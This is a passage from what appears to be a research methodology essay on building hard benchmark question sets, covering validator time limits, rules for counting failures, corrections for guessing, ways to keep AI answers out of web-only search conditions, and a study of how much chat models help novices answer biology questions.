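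Under any of these rules, a question that validators fail to solve may still be solvable with more time. In K-BrowseComp's trial, 44 of the 60 attempts reached the 30-minute limit without an answer. Those people might have needed another five minutes or five days, so the paper says that its results do not measure how people would do with unrestricted time.

Statisticians call such observations censored because the solving time is known to be longer than 30 minutes, but not by how much. Leaving them out makes questions look easier than they are. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), which timed people on various tasks, removed the times of people who gave wrong answers. That may be reasonable when most people succeed. On K-BrowseComp, however, most attempts used the full 30 minutes without finding the answer, and an average over only the nine successful attempts could not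 exceed 30 minutes.

Descriptions of time limits also change as people repeat them. K-BrowseComp describes BrowseComp as a set of questions that people with a browser cannot solve within two hours, although LiveBrowseComp's annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. Reports often don't state a time limit at all. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests for AI models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included human results, only one stated a time limit.

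### How much difference the budget makes

A simple model shows how strongly the result depends on the time budget. Suppose a validator's chance of finding the answer in the next minute is the same however long they have already searched. Solving times then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that a validator finds the answer within time *t* is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median solving time.

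The table covers a question with a median solving time of 60 minutes, meaning half of all validators would solve it within an hour. It gives the chance that one validator solves the question and the chance that three validators working independently all fail.

| Time budget | One validator succeeds | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| 30 minutes | 29% | 35% |
| 90 minutes | 65% | 4% |
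| Two hours | 75% | 1.6% |

This question is not especially difficult, since an ordinary validator has an even chance of solving it in an hour. Yet it would go unsolved 89% of the time with a single validator and a 10-minute limit, as in BrowseComp, and about one time in three with three validators who have 30 minutes each.

If a new tool makes each validator four times faster, the median time falls from 60 minutes to 15. The chance that all three fail within 30 minutes, which is what the question needs to pass, drops from 35% to 1.6%. Saving time is enough to cause this drop, even if the tool does nothing the validators could not have done themselves.

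### Where the model holds and where it breaks down

The model assumes that someone who keeps searching is as likely to find the answer in each additional minute as in the first. The BrowseComp result is a partial test of this assumption. If every question had the same median solving time and people stopped at exactly two hours, a 30% solve rate would imply a median of almost four hours. Some people may have searched for longer than the required two hours, which would make the median even longer.

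But the same 30% could also arise if 40% of the questions have a median solving time of one hour and the other 60% are impossible. Three-quarters of the solvable questions would be solved within two hours, which again gives 30%. After eight hours, about 76% of all questions would be solved if they are all alike, but about 40% if most are impossible. The truth is probably in between, because questions differ in difficulty and Wang and colleagues' checks suggest that some have faults that no amount of searching would overcome.

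This also affects the calculation for three validators. All three are likely to fail on a question that is unusually obscure or badly worded, so their failures are not independent. Cubing the average failure rate will therefore underestimate how many questions survive.

The biology study challenges the model more strongly. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer and their confidence every 30 minutes. Under the model, if the median time to a correct answer is one hour, the share of correct answers should rise from 29% at the first checkpoint to 50% at the second and 65% at the third. Instead, the scores of novices with only the web "remained largely static".

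Weak incentives might explain some of this, since most of these participants were offered no bonus and could stop if they had made no progress since the last checkpoint. They probably don't explain all of it, because novices with chat models kept improving on most of the question sets under the same rules. On two of the sets, experts given web access and 15 to 30 minutes scored about three and four times as high as web-only novices given up to 90 minutes.

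The contrast with BrowseComp makes sense given how people use an extra hour. Someone looking for an obscure college gets closer to the answer with each candidate they rule out, but someone who doesn't understand a laboratory method may spend the hour reading pages they can't evaluate. Learning the method is possible but slow. In a coding task, one web-only participant reported watching a whole video course to understand what a single program did.

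More time helps most with questions whose answers people have to locate. When validators lack the expertise to answer, a longer search adds less, and researchers may learn more by recruiting better-qualified outsiders. Asking validators for their best answer at regular intervals, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps show which situation applies. If validators are still solving questions at a steady rate when time runs out, the time limit is too short.

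The same reasoning can help researchers divide a fixed number of hours into attempts. In the exponential model, three two-hour attempts and twelve half-hour attempts are equally likely to solve a question, because only the total time matters. In practice, long attempts suit questions that take a while to understand before the search can begin, while short attempts by people from several fields are more likely to reveal that someone outside the subject already knows enough to answer.

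## Deciding what counts as failure

After three validators have tried a question, the researcher decides whether to keep it based on which attempts count as failures and how many failures the question needs to pass. Depending on these choices, the researcher can end up discarding more than half of a set even when the validators know nothing about the subject, or keeping a question that most non-experts answer correctly.

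### How an attempt can end

Wrong answers are worth comparing with each other. If three people guess blindly among four options, they all pick the same wrong one only about 5% of the time. When three validators do agree on a wrong answer, that option may be unusually tempting, or the answer key may be wrong. An expert should find out which before the question goes into the set.

A validator may also give no answer. This is plainly a failure if the question asks for a film title, but it is less clear how to score it on a multiple-choice question. In *Tampered ML* (2026), validators compared two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw. They picked the original in 123 of 210 comparisons and the flawed version in 73, and marked the other 14 as unclear. Their accuracy is 59% if "unclear" counts as wrong, 63% if those comparisons are excluded, and 62% if each earns half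 a point, the average score for a guess between two versions.

A "don't know" option reduces guessing, but it can hide what people partly know. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a paper on tests of autism knowledge, describes participants who can rule out one or two options but are unsure about the rest. Some of them would choose correctly if they had to answer. It is therefore safer to ask every validator for a best answer and, separately, whether they would rather have declined.

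If nobody makes progress on a question, the question itself may be flawed. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a course built around writing a question set. The course screens out questions on which no AI model makes a meaningful attempt to search, because they may be poorly defined. Three blank answers from people are reason to suspect the same problem.

Lucky guesses are harder to deal with. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* points out that a lucky guess is an outcome, not a strategy. The validator does the same thing whether the guess turns out right or wrong, so a correct choice alone doesn't show that they knew the answer. The researcher has to either tolerate an occasional lucky answer or discard some good questions.

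A validator can also reason badly and still answer correctly. Someone asked which of four compounds has the highest boiling point might pick the right one because it has the longest name. This should not count as solving the question, but a valid shortcut should. David Rein, writing about GPQA on an NYU blog, describes a quantum physics question that invites a long calculation. One expert pointed out that a solver could instead check which options satisfied two general conditions. A non-expert who found those conditions online and applied them would have solved the question, even if the writer had intended a harder method.

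Rein's NYU post says that a question could enter GPQA Diamond even if only one expert was right, as long as the other had made a clear mistake. Because an expert may agree with the answer key for the wrong reason, he puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%. He suspects such cases are rare but hasn't measured them, and the only way he can think of to do so is for writers and validators to talk through each question together.

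For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to revise a question, for example by changing the number of answer options, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Finally, a validator may find the answer too late. Someone who needs 50 minutes under a 30-minute limit has failed, so the question stays. Dropping it would in effect extend the time limit, but only for questions where a validator happened to keep working. The researcher should still record the late success, because it shows that a person outside the field can solve the question.

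### What confidence ratings and evidence add

Researchers can ask validators how likely their answers are to be right. Someone guessing blindly among four options should say 25%, so a right answer rated near that level is probably luck. Researchers might therefore count a right answer as a solution only if the validator rated it at 50% or more. They should choose this threshold before seeing the results, since moving it changes which questions stay. The rule also requires a rating for every answer, and *Tampered ML*'s validators gave one for only 168 of the 210 comparisons.

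Ratings are less useful against bad reasoning. The person who chose the compound with the longest name may be quite sure of it.

It helps to have validators record how they got from the question to the answer, as the annotators who tested the difficulty of *LiveBrowseComp* questions had to do. If the answer is a film title, any careful reader can check each clue against its page. If the answer is a derivation, the evidence is the validator's working, and someone from the field has to read it. Checking the evidence adds work, but only for right answers. People can also choose an answer first and justify it afterwards, so a plausible chain of evidence doesn't prove that they reached the answer that way. When an answer is right but poorly supported, the researcher can ask another validator to try the question.

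Researchers can also make lucky guesses rarer. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes asking a model the same question ten times and crediting it only if it is right every time. People would remember their first answer, so a researcher could instead give them a second version of a calculation with different numbers. Someone guessing among four options each time would have a one in 16 chance of getting both right.

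*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) suggests combining the options from several questions into one list. With five questions of four options each, a blind guess on any one question is right one time in 20 instead of one in four. Someone who recognises the right answer can still pick it, as long as no other option on the list also answers the question. The paper proposes this for testing models, but it would work for validators too.

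### How often a question passes

Suppose that each of three validators has the same probability *p* of choosing the right answer, and that their results are independent. The probability that all three are wrong is (1 − *p*)³. The probability that exactly one is right is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², because any of the three could be the one who succeeds. A question therefore passes a rule that requires at least two wrong answers with probability

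(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = (1 − *p*)²(1 + 2*p*).

| Accuracy of each validator | Passes if at least two of three are wrong | Passes if all three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 22% | 2.7% |

Blind guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%, so the top row describes a question to which no validator knows the answer. Requiring three wrong answers discards 58% of these questions because somebody guessed correctly. Requiring only two reduces that loss to 16%, but also keeps more than a fifth of the questions that validators get right 70% of the time.

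The number of options makes a large difference. With a combined list of 20, a question that nobody can answer would meet the requirement of three wrong answers 86% of the time, so the researcher could apply this strict requirement without losing many such questions.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

A validator's accuracy includes lucky guesses, whereas the solve rate, *s*, is the share of attempts in which validators reach the answer by other means. If validators either know the answer or guess evenly among four options, as in the estimate for GPQA's non-experts, then

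*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/4, which gives *s* = (4*p* − 1)/3.

If GPQA's non-experts had a solve rate of 12%, they would have known the answer in 12 of every 100 attempts and guessed correctly in another 22, so nearly two-thirds of their right answers would have come from guessing.

Examiners have used an equivalent correction for a century. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) reviews 21 ways of scoring such questions and traces this one to 1924. It takes the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, a blind guesser on average gets three questions wrong for every one right, so the correction removes one right answer for every three wrong ones. For 34 right and 66 wrong, the corrected score is 34 − 66/3 = 12.

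According to Kanzow and colleagues, the main criticism of the correction is that people rarely either know an answer completely or guess blindly. They may also get a question wrong for other reasons, such as marking the wrong box. Partial knowledge and errors of this kind are both common, and either can make the correction quite inaccurate.

One is partial knowledge. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* notes that guesses are rarely entirely random, because people use what they know to compare or eliminate options. If GPQA's non-experts could rule out one option on every question and then guessed among the other three, they would score 33% without knowing any answers. Their solve rate would then be only about 1%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) applies the same know-or-guess model to AI systems and also says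 that partial knowledge makes the true share of known answers lower than the formula gives.

Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes GPQA's wrong options as designed to attract non-experts. Someone who doesn't know the answer may then do worse than a blind guesser. In *AUDITA* (2026), a set of questions about audio recordings, plausible wrong options helped push some models' accuracy below 25%. If GPQA's non-experts chose correctly only 15% of the time when they didn't know the answer, their 34% accuracy would imply that they solved about 22% of the questions.

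Both effects probably occur in GPQA and partly cancel out. The 12% is a reasonable central estimate, but the accuracy figure alone can't rule out 1% or 22%.

### Why kept questions look harder than they are

Suppose three validators guess blindly on 1,000 four-option questions, and the researcher keeps each question that at least two of them get wrong. About 844 questions stay. All three validators were wrong on half of these, and one was right on the other half. The validators therefore got 422 of their 2,531 answers to the kept questions right, an accuracy of 16.7%.

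This is well below the 25% expected from chance because the selection rule has removed many of the lucky guesses, though the researcher might think that the wrong options are misleading people. Three new guessers would score 25% on the same questions. If the rule had required all three validators to answer wrongly, they would have scored zero on the kept set, however easy the questions were.

The same thing happens whenever people use a noisy measurement to select something and then report that measurement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a case in which developers test a change to an AI system and accept it if the test shows an improvement. The change makes the system worse, and the test's typical error is as large as the harm. The test is right on average, but when the developers accept the change, the test has overstated its benefit by about one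 and a half times that error, which makes a harmful change look useful.

Humanity's Last Exam shows the effect. Four of the models that had screened its questions still scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished set. Some of this could come from the multiple-choice questions, where the rule allowed one success. Phan and colleagues also point to randomness, since a model that fails a question once may answer it correctly the next time. They deliberately left such questions in.

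Measuring the difficulty of the kept questions therefore requires a new panel, like the one *LiveBrowseComp* used for its comparison with BrowseComp. It should also have a different mix of backgrounds. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that selecting questions one model fails can make the set unfairly hard for related models. Similarly, if all three original validators were chemists, the kept questions might be the ones that chemists find hard, and a physicist might do much better.

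GPQA's headline figures probably avoid this problem. According to Rein's NYU post, the experts' 65% covers all the questions his team collected, before any filtering. If the non-experts' 34% covers the same questions, selection did not lower it. Selection would lower the original non-experts' score on Diamond, because a question enters Diamond only if at most one of its three non-experts answered it correctly.

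### Three failures on a free-answer question

When a question asks for a name or a number instead of offering options, lucky guesses are usually rare enough to ignore. Accuracy then equals the solve rate, *s*, and the probability that three validators all fail is (1 − *s*)³. A question with a solve rate of 30% survives about one time in three, and one with a rate of 50%, one time in eight.

By the same formula, three failures are weak evidence about a single question. If 63% of non-experts could solve it, three in a row would still fail about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Three failures therefore rule out only solve rates above about 63% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a question that most non-experts would solve could still pass.

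Three failures make a low solve rate more likely. If the candidate questions had solve rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a quarter of them would go unsolved in three attempts, and those questions would have an average solve rate of 20%. But this estimate depends on how the candidates' solve rates were spread, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

To show at the 5% significance level that a question's solve rate is below 10%, a researcher needs 29 straight failures. If the solve rate were 10%, the chance of 28 straight failures would be 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 would be 4.7%. The validators also need to be a fair sample of the people the claim is about, since 29 students from one department may all lack the same piece of knowledge.

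Few projects could pay for 29 non-expert attempts per question. Rein's NYU post gives a rough budget of 20 minutes per attempt, at almost $100 an hour. At that rate, 29 attempts would cost nearly $1,000. The attempts actually took longer, which Rein attributes to the non-experts' own interest and to large bonuses for correct answers.

### Choosing between strict and lenient rules

This comparison of the rules uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate questions, each with four options. Non-experts can only guess on 500 of them. The other 500 are easy, and each validator has a 70% chance of getting any one of them right. Under the last rule in the table, if exactly one of the three validators is right, two more people try the question, and it stays only if both are wrong.

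| Rule for keeping a question | Hard questions kept | Easy questions kept | Easy share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three wrong | 422 | 108 | 20% |
| All three wrong | 211 | 14 | 6% |
| All three wrong, or one right and two more people wrong | 330 | 22 | 6% |

Requiring three wrong answers produces a much cleaner set but loses more than half of the hard questions. At Rein's budget of about two hours of paid time, or $200, per question, the 289 lost questions represent about $58,000 of work. Having two more people try a question after a single correct answer saves 119 of them and leaves the set almost as clean. This adds about 600 attempts to the original 3,000, which is far cheaper than writing new questions.

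The case for discarding a question if any validator solves it is stronger when answers are free-form. Nobody guesses the answer, so a question that no non-expert can solve always passes. This strict rule still discards some questions that are merely very hard. For example, if each validator has a 10% chance of solving a question, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three will solve it. Losing these questions is reasonable if the aim is to keep only those that non-experts can't answer.

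A stricter rule for non-experts can increase the share of kept questions that have a wrong answer key. If the key marks an option so implausible that no validator chooses it, the question will always pass. A sound question that validators can only guess at will pass just 42% of the time if all three must answer wrongly. If 5% of the hard candidates have this fault, they will make up about 11% of the kept set under that rule, compared with about 6% if at least two of the three must be wrong. A stricter rule therefore makes the set more dependent on experts to catch its errors.

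Wrongly discarded questions are also easier to find than wrongly kept ones. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a filter that removed 6,113 exam questions because they relied on a missing picture. Its developers could count the wrong deletions by looking through what the filter had removed. To find the faulty questions it had missed, they had to go through all 148 subjects again, and they withdrew another 2,180. In a search test, the researcher can likewise re-examine the discarded questions, but can't distinguish the easy questions that were kept from the rest until a new panel tries them.

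An imperfect rule can still support a claim about the whole set. Suppose a fresh panel makes one attempt at each of 200 free-answer questions and solves 20. The average solve rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. But for any one of the unsolved questions, a single new failure rules out only solve rates above 95%. *Tampered ML* similarly covered more questions instead of getting several judgments on each when experts were scarce.

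In his NYU post, Rein argues that a question set containing mistakes can still rank models usefully until their scores reach the rate at which experts agree with the answer key.

For a sandwiching experiment, the average solve rate is often enough, because the researcher compares groups over many questions. But an average of 10% could mean that every question has a 10% solve rate, or that anyone can solve 20 out of 200 questions and nobody can solve the rest. A researcher who wants to study a few questions, or to present one of them as too hard for non-experts, needs many attempts at those questions.

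## Keeping AI out of the web-search condition

GPQA let its non-experts use the web but not language models. This rule was easy to follow in 2023, when search engines mostly returned links and people had to visit a separate website to use a chat model. Google's results now often begin with an AI-written answer, so a validator can break the rule just by running a search.

Unaided web search means searching and reading web pages without AI-written answers or a chat model. To test it today, a researcher has to hide AI-written answers from validators and check whether they got help elsewhere.

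### AI answers in Google Search

Google began adding AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results in May 2024. 9to5Google (2024) noted that they sometimes pushed ordinary links out of view. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, puts their audience at more than 2 billion people a month.

Google Search also contains a chatbot called AI Mode, which people usually have to click to enter. However, Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment based on tests from May to July 2026, reports that attaching a photo or file to a query opens AI Mode automatically. It also reports that since May 2026 every AI Overview has included a box for follow-up questions that leads to AI Mode. A validator who searches with a photo of the question is therefore using a chat model, perhaps without realising it.

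Users can't switch off Google's AI Overviews. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, people who want only text links can select a "Web" filter after they search. By then the normal results page has already loaded, and a validator may have seen the answer in the summary, since a name or a number can be read at a glance.

In autumn 2026, American school districts that had banned students from using AI asked Google for a version of Search without it. Google refused, saying that AI and Search are deeply integrated and that schools that ban AI will lose Search. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that Los Angeles still removed AI Overviews from its school devices. Parents raised the matter at a Friday meeting, and the summaries were gone by Monday. The district probably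 used another company's software, and Fairfax County in Virginia reportedly wrote its own browser plug-ins.

Someone who controls the device can evidently separate the links from the AI answers, as an academic also argues in CNA's *I don’t want AI in my online search* (2026). But researchers shouldn't count on Google to provide a switch. In NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026), a former employee suggests that Google has a legal motive not to. Google recently defeated two lawsuits in which publishers argued that AI Overviews were a separate product from Search, and a switch would be evidence for the publishers' argument. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced by this explanation, but did not rule it out.

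### Controlling the browser

The simplest control is to make the Web filter the default, so that validators never see the normal results page. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) explains how to do this in Chrome by adding a custom search engine with "udm=14" in its address. For other browsers, 9to5Google lists websites that redirect searches to the same view.

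The filter also removes some features unrelated to chat models. Corbett lost news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the search bar's calculator. These losses are minor, but they make searching slightly harder than it was for GPQA's validators. Researchers can provide a separate calculator to replace the one in the search bar.

Adding "-ai" to a query also removes the summary, but it works by excluding results that contain the word "AI", which makes it a poor choice for questions about computing. It could also exclude many pages in Italian, where *ai* is a common word meaning "to the". Browser extensions can hide the summaries without changing the query, but they work by removing parts of the page's code, so a change to Google's design could break them partway through a study.

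Validators can easily undo any of these settings. A managed browser prevents this because only the researcher can change its settings, and it can also block chat websites. The researcher should test it by running searches, because the names of settings can mislead. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* points out that an organisation can restrict Google's Gemini chatbot and enforce its SafeSearch filter while users still get AI Overviews and AI Mode. Los Angeles disabled AI Mode at the start of the school year, but students kept seeing AI Overviews until November.

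Blocking websites has limits too. AI Mode is part of Google Search, so blocking Google's address would also block ordinary searches. Other search engines, document editors and shopping sites have their own AI features, and no blocklist will include them all. If the researcher blocks too much, validators may lose access to pages they need, and the question will look harder than it is. Validators could also use AI on their phones, which a managed browser doesn't control.

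### What the novice study could detect

The biology study by Zhang and colleagues took care to keep AI out of its web-only group, using fairly light controls. Novices in that group had to use Google's Web tab. The platform that hosted the study's chat models recorded every request to them, and the researchers gave each question set a code name to make cheating harder.

These records would have shown if a web-only participant used one of the study's own models, but not if someone asked a chatbot on a personal account or a phone, or read an AI Overview before switching to the Web tab. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the use of models outside the platform. They consider it unlikely because most people doing the written tasks worked on site and earned nothing extra for right answers.

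That is a reasonable argument, but a tired person paid by the hour can still save effort by asking a chatbot. The ten people who did the written tasks also alternated between the two conditions, so they knew how much easier the work was with a model. The argument about pay doesn't cover the 47 people who did the coding tasks.

Undetected AI use would have raised the web-only group's scores and made the chat models look less helpful than they were, so it can't explain why novices did so much better with the models. Cheating is a bigger problem when researchers are selecting questions, because a single correct answer obtained with AI can lead them to discard a good question.

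### Logs, pay and exit questions

A fuller log would cover validators' searches as well as their requests to a model. Ideally, it would include a screen recording, because repeating a search later may not show what the validator saw. Common Sense Media found that Google's AI features answered the same question differently from one search to the next, and that responses varied with the user's location and account.

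If a validator gives the right answer but visited no page that contains it and wrote down no working, they may have got it from a chatbot or already known it. Asking them to explain the answer can help the researcher tell which.

Bonuses for correct answers also reward cheating, so a researcher might offer them only where someone can supervise, such as in a room where validators hand in their phones. Validators working from home would get an hourly wage instead, though some of them would make less effort. Supervised sessions cost more and limit recruitment to people who live nearby, but no software can replace the supervision.

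Exit questions can reveal accidental exposure to AI, which validators have little reason to hide. It helps to ask separately whether an AI-written summary appeared, whether they read it, and whether they opened a chat model, because some people won't think of reading a summary as using AI. The researcher should promise validators that their answers won't affect their pay.

People who cheated on purpose may still deny it, but a coin toss can give them some protection. When asked whether they cheated, each validator tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 120 of 200 validators say yes, about 100 of them said it because of the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, so about 20% of validators cheated. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%, and it can't identify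 which attempts to discard.

Researchers can also plant questions to which popular chat models all give the same unusual wrong answer. A validator who gives that answer has probably used one of the models. These questions need to be replaced regularly, because a newer model may get them right.

### How covert AI use distorts the set

Suppose validators have a 5% chance of answering a free-answer question correctly with web search alone, and an 80% chance if they secretly use a chat model. The table shows how the results change as more validators cheat, assuming three people try the question independently.

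| Validators who secretly use a chat model | Apparent solve rate | Kept if all three fail | Kept if at least two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 86% | 99% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 51% | 90% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 38% | 81% |

If one validator in five cheats, a rule that discards a question after any success loses almost half of these questions. The more lenient rule loses a tenth, because one cheating validator can't remove a question alone. The strict rule therefore depends much more on validators' honesty.

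Covert AI use also changes which questions are kept. Suppose a chat model always gets half of the candidate questions right and the other half wrong, and every question has a 5% solve rate without AI. If 20% of validators submit the model's answer, a rule that keeps a question only when three validators fail it will keep 44% of the questions the model gets right and 88% of those it gets wrong. The share of questions the model can answer then falls from half of the candidates to a third of the final set.

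Letting validators use an AI model would distort a sandwiching experiment with that model. Questions the model answers correctly would tend to be removed, so it would be wrong more often on the final set than on the original candidates and would look like a worse assistant than it is. Questions with a wrong answer key would also be more likely to stay in the set, because a correct answer from the model wouldn't match the key.

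A well-enforced ban has the opposite problem, since it keeps questions that ordinary users can now answer. A historian who has only web pages might fail to answer the question about a pendulum clock on a mountain, yet an AI Overview might answer it as soon as the historian types it into Google. It would then be odd to call the question "Google-proof", because a Google search returns the answer.

### People who won't work without AI

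Some people refuse to take part in a study if they can't use AI, so the volunteers may not be typical. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in an experiment that began in August 2025 and measured how much AI speeds up software developers. Developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reports that significantly more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason.

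METR considers the resulting data unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, which makes sense if the missing developers and tasks were the ones that benefit most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred a different group, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the AI-free tasks.

If some people decline to work without AI, a search test could make questions look easier or harder than they are for most people. Heavy AI users may stay away, leaving validators who are unusually good at ordinary searching and making answers look easier to find. Questions will look harder if the most capable people stay away because they resent slow work. Recording how many people decline, and why, would at least show how large the problem is.

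### Whether to keep the AI-free condition

The main reason to keep AI out of the web-search condition is to measure what people can do without it. Oversight researchers need that baseline to see what a model adds. If the comparison group reads AI Overviews, the experiment only compares two amounts of AI help.

Researchers still use AI-free baselines for this reason. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at planning machine-learning experiments. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, but the same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for both groups. A search test could also restrict only some uses of AI, for example by allowing machine translation but not chat models.

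An AI-free condition also makes it easier to compare new questions with GPQA, whose non-experts worked under a similar rule. The comparison is still imperfect because the web has changed since 2023. Google's Web filter removes the AI Overview, but some pages that validators now find will be AI-written, and others may contain published test answers.

The main objection to banning AI tools is that few people search without AI any more. Common Sense Media's 2026 census found that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results. A supervisor checking a model's work would probably have AI tools too, so a question that resists unaided search may not be difficult in practice. Enforcing the ban also costs money that could pay for more validators.

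A test condition that lets validators use Google exactly as it comes is hard to define. A validator who types a follow-up question in the box under an AI Overview enters AI Mode, so the researcher would have to decide whether to allow follow-up questions. Google can also change the results page between validators' sessions.

Whether to allow AI depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Search without AI is the right condition for testing whether a question requires expertise that the validator lacks, and a small supervised group is better for this than a large unsupervised one. To find out whether people can answer a question today, the researcher has to let them use AI.

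## What non-experts achieve with chat tools

Novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues answered about 5% of the questions correctly using only the web. When they could also use chat models, they answered more than 17% correctly, and on some question sets they outscored experts who had the web but no model. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

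### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The ten people who alternated between the two conditions worked on six of the eight task sets over two months. The other 47, who had technical training and programming experience, worked on the two sets of coding tasks, and each worked in only one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes per question to 13 hours for the longest coding task.

Participants in the model condition could choose among the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, a search agent that reads web pages and writes a report.

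The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it measures the change in right answers per wrong answer, not in the share of answers that were right. Accuracy rose from 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The odds rose about fourfold, from one right answer for every 19 wrong to one for fewer than five wrong.

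On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written virology questions, novices scored 5.1% with the web and 27.7% with AI models, while experts with the web scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the web and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher than novices with models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

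These scores look low partly because of the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true statements and no others. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five statements would be right one time in 32, or about 3%. The web-only score of 5.1% on the virology test is not much better than guessing, so novices with a browser could answer almost none of its questions.

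The virology questions were much easier for novices with a chat model than for those with only web search. If a novice's chance of solving each question equalled the group's average score, three novices with only web search would leave 85% of the questions unsolved, and three with a chat model would leave 38%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so both percentages would be somewhat higher.

Models did not help on the longest coding task, where web-only participants scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper, which they suggest changed the task from finding the right source to interpreting it. If so, part of the models' benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find information they could not find alone. The evidence is weak, though, because the instructions for this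 task accidentally left out a required section.

### Few people and unequal comparisons

Most questions had only two participants, and those from Humanity's Last Exam had one, which is too few to judge any single question. The same ten people produced all the results on the six question sets without coding tasks, so a few unusually patient or impatient participants could have shifted the scores.

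Participants knew which condition they were in. Someone who expects to need a model may give up sooner without one, especially when paid hourly with no bonus. That would make the model seem more helpful than it is.

The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had much less time. A novice with a model can do better than an expert without one, but the scores don't show how the two would compare if both had a model, or if the experts had more time.

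Some participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, a set on practical biology research, posted in full online. The researchers therefore stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where participants found only a few questions, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

The participants were novices, whereas GPQA's validators were scientists from other fields. A skilled non-expert would probably score higher with the web alone, and might be better at noticing when a model's explanation is inconsistent. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, so the novices' improvement is a poor estimate of how much a model would help a physicist answer biology questions.

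### Why models alone often did better

Novices with models often scored lower than the models did without them. The table gives results for four of the sets.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

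On the molecular biology test, novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying a strong model's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people did not get the best available help from the models. Participants chose which models to use and how to word their prompts, whereas the models working alone received each question in full and in a standard format.

Humanity's Last Exam may not be a real exception, because this part of the study had only 18 questions. A score of 27.8% equals five right answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% corresponds to about four. Some of the questions were online in full, so one lucky find could account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions.

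Of the novices with models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. But they mainly checked against the web, and novices using the web alone rarely reached the right answer. When novices said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them.

People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps someone pass a test when the model is usually right, but it doesn't help a supervisor find the cases where the model is wrong.

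### When a person's judgment adds something

A short calculation shows what a person has to do to improve on a model. Suppose the model answers a fraction *m* of the questions correctly. The person keeps a fraction *a* of its right answers and replaces a fraction *r* of its wrong answers with right ones. Their accuracy is then

*ma* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

This is higher than *m* only if the person corrects more wrong answers than the number of right answers they spoil.

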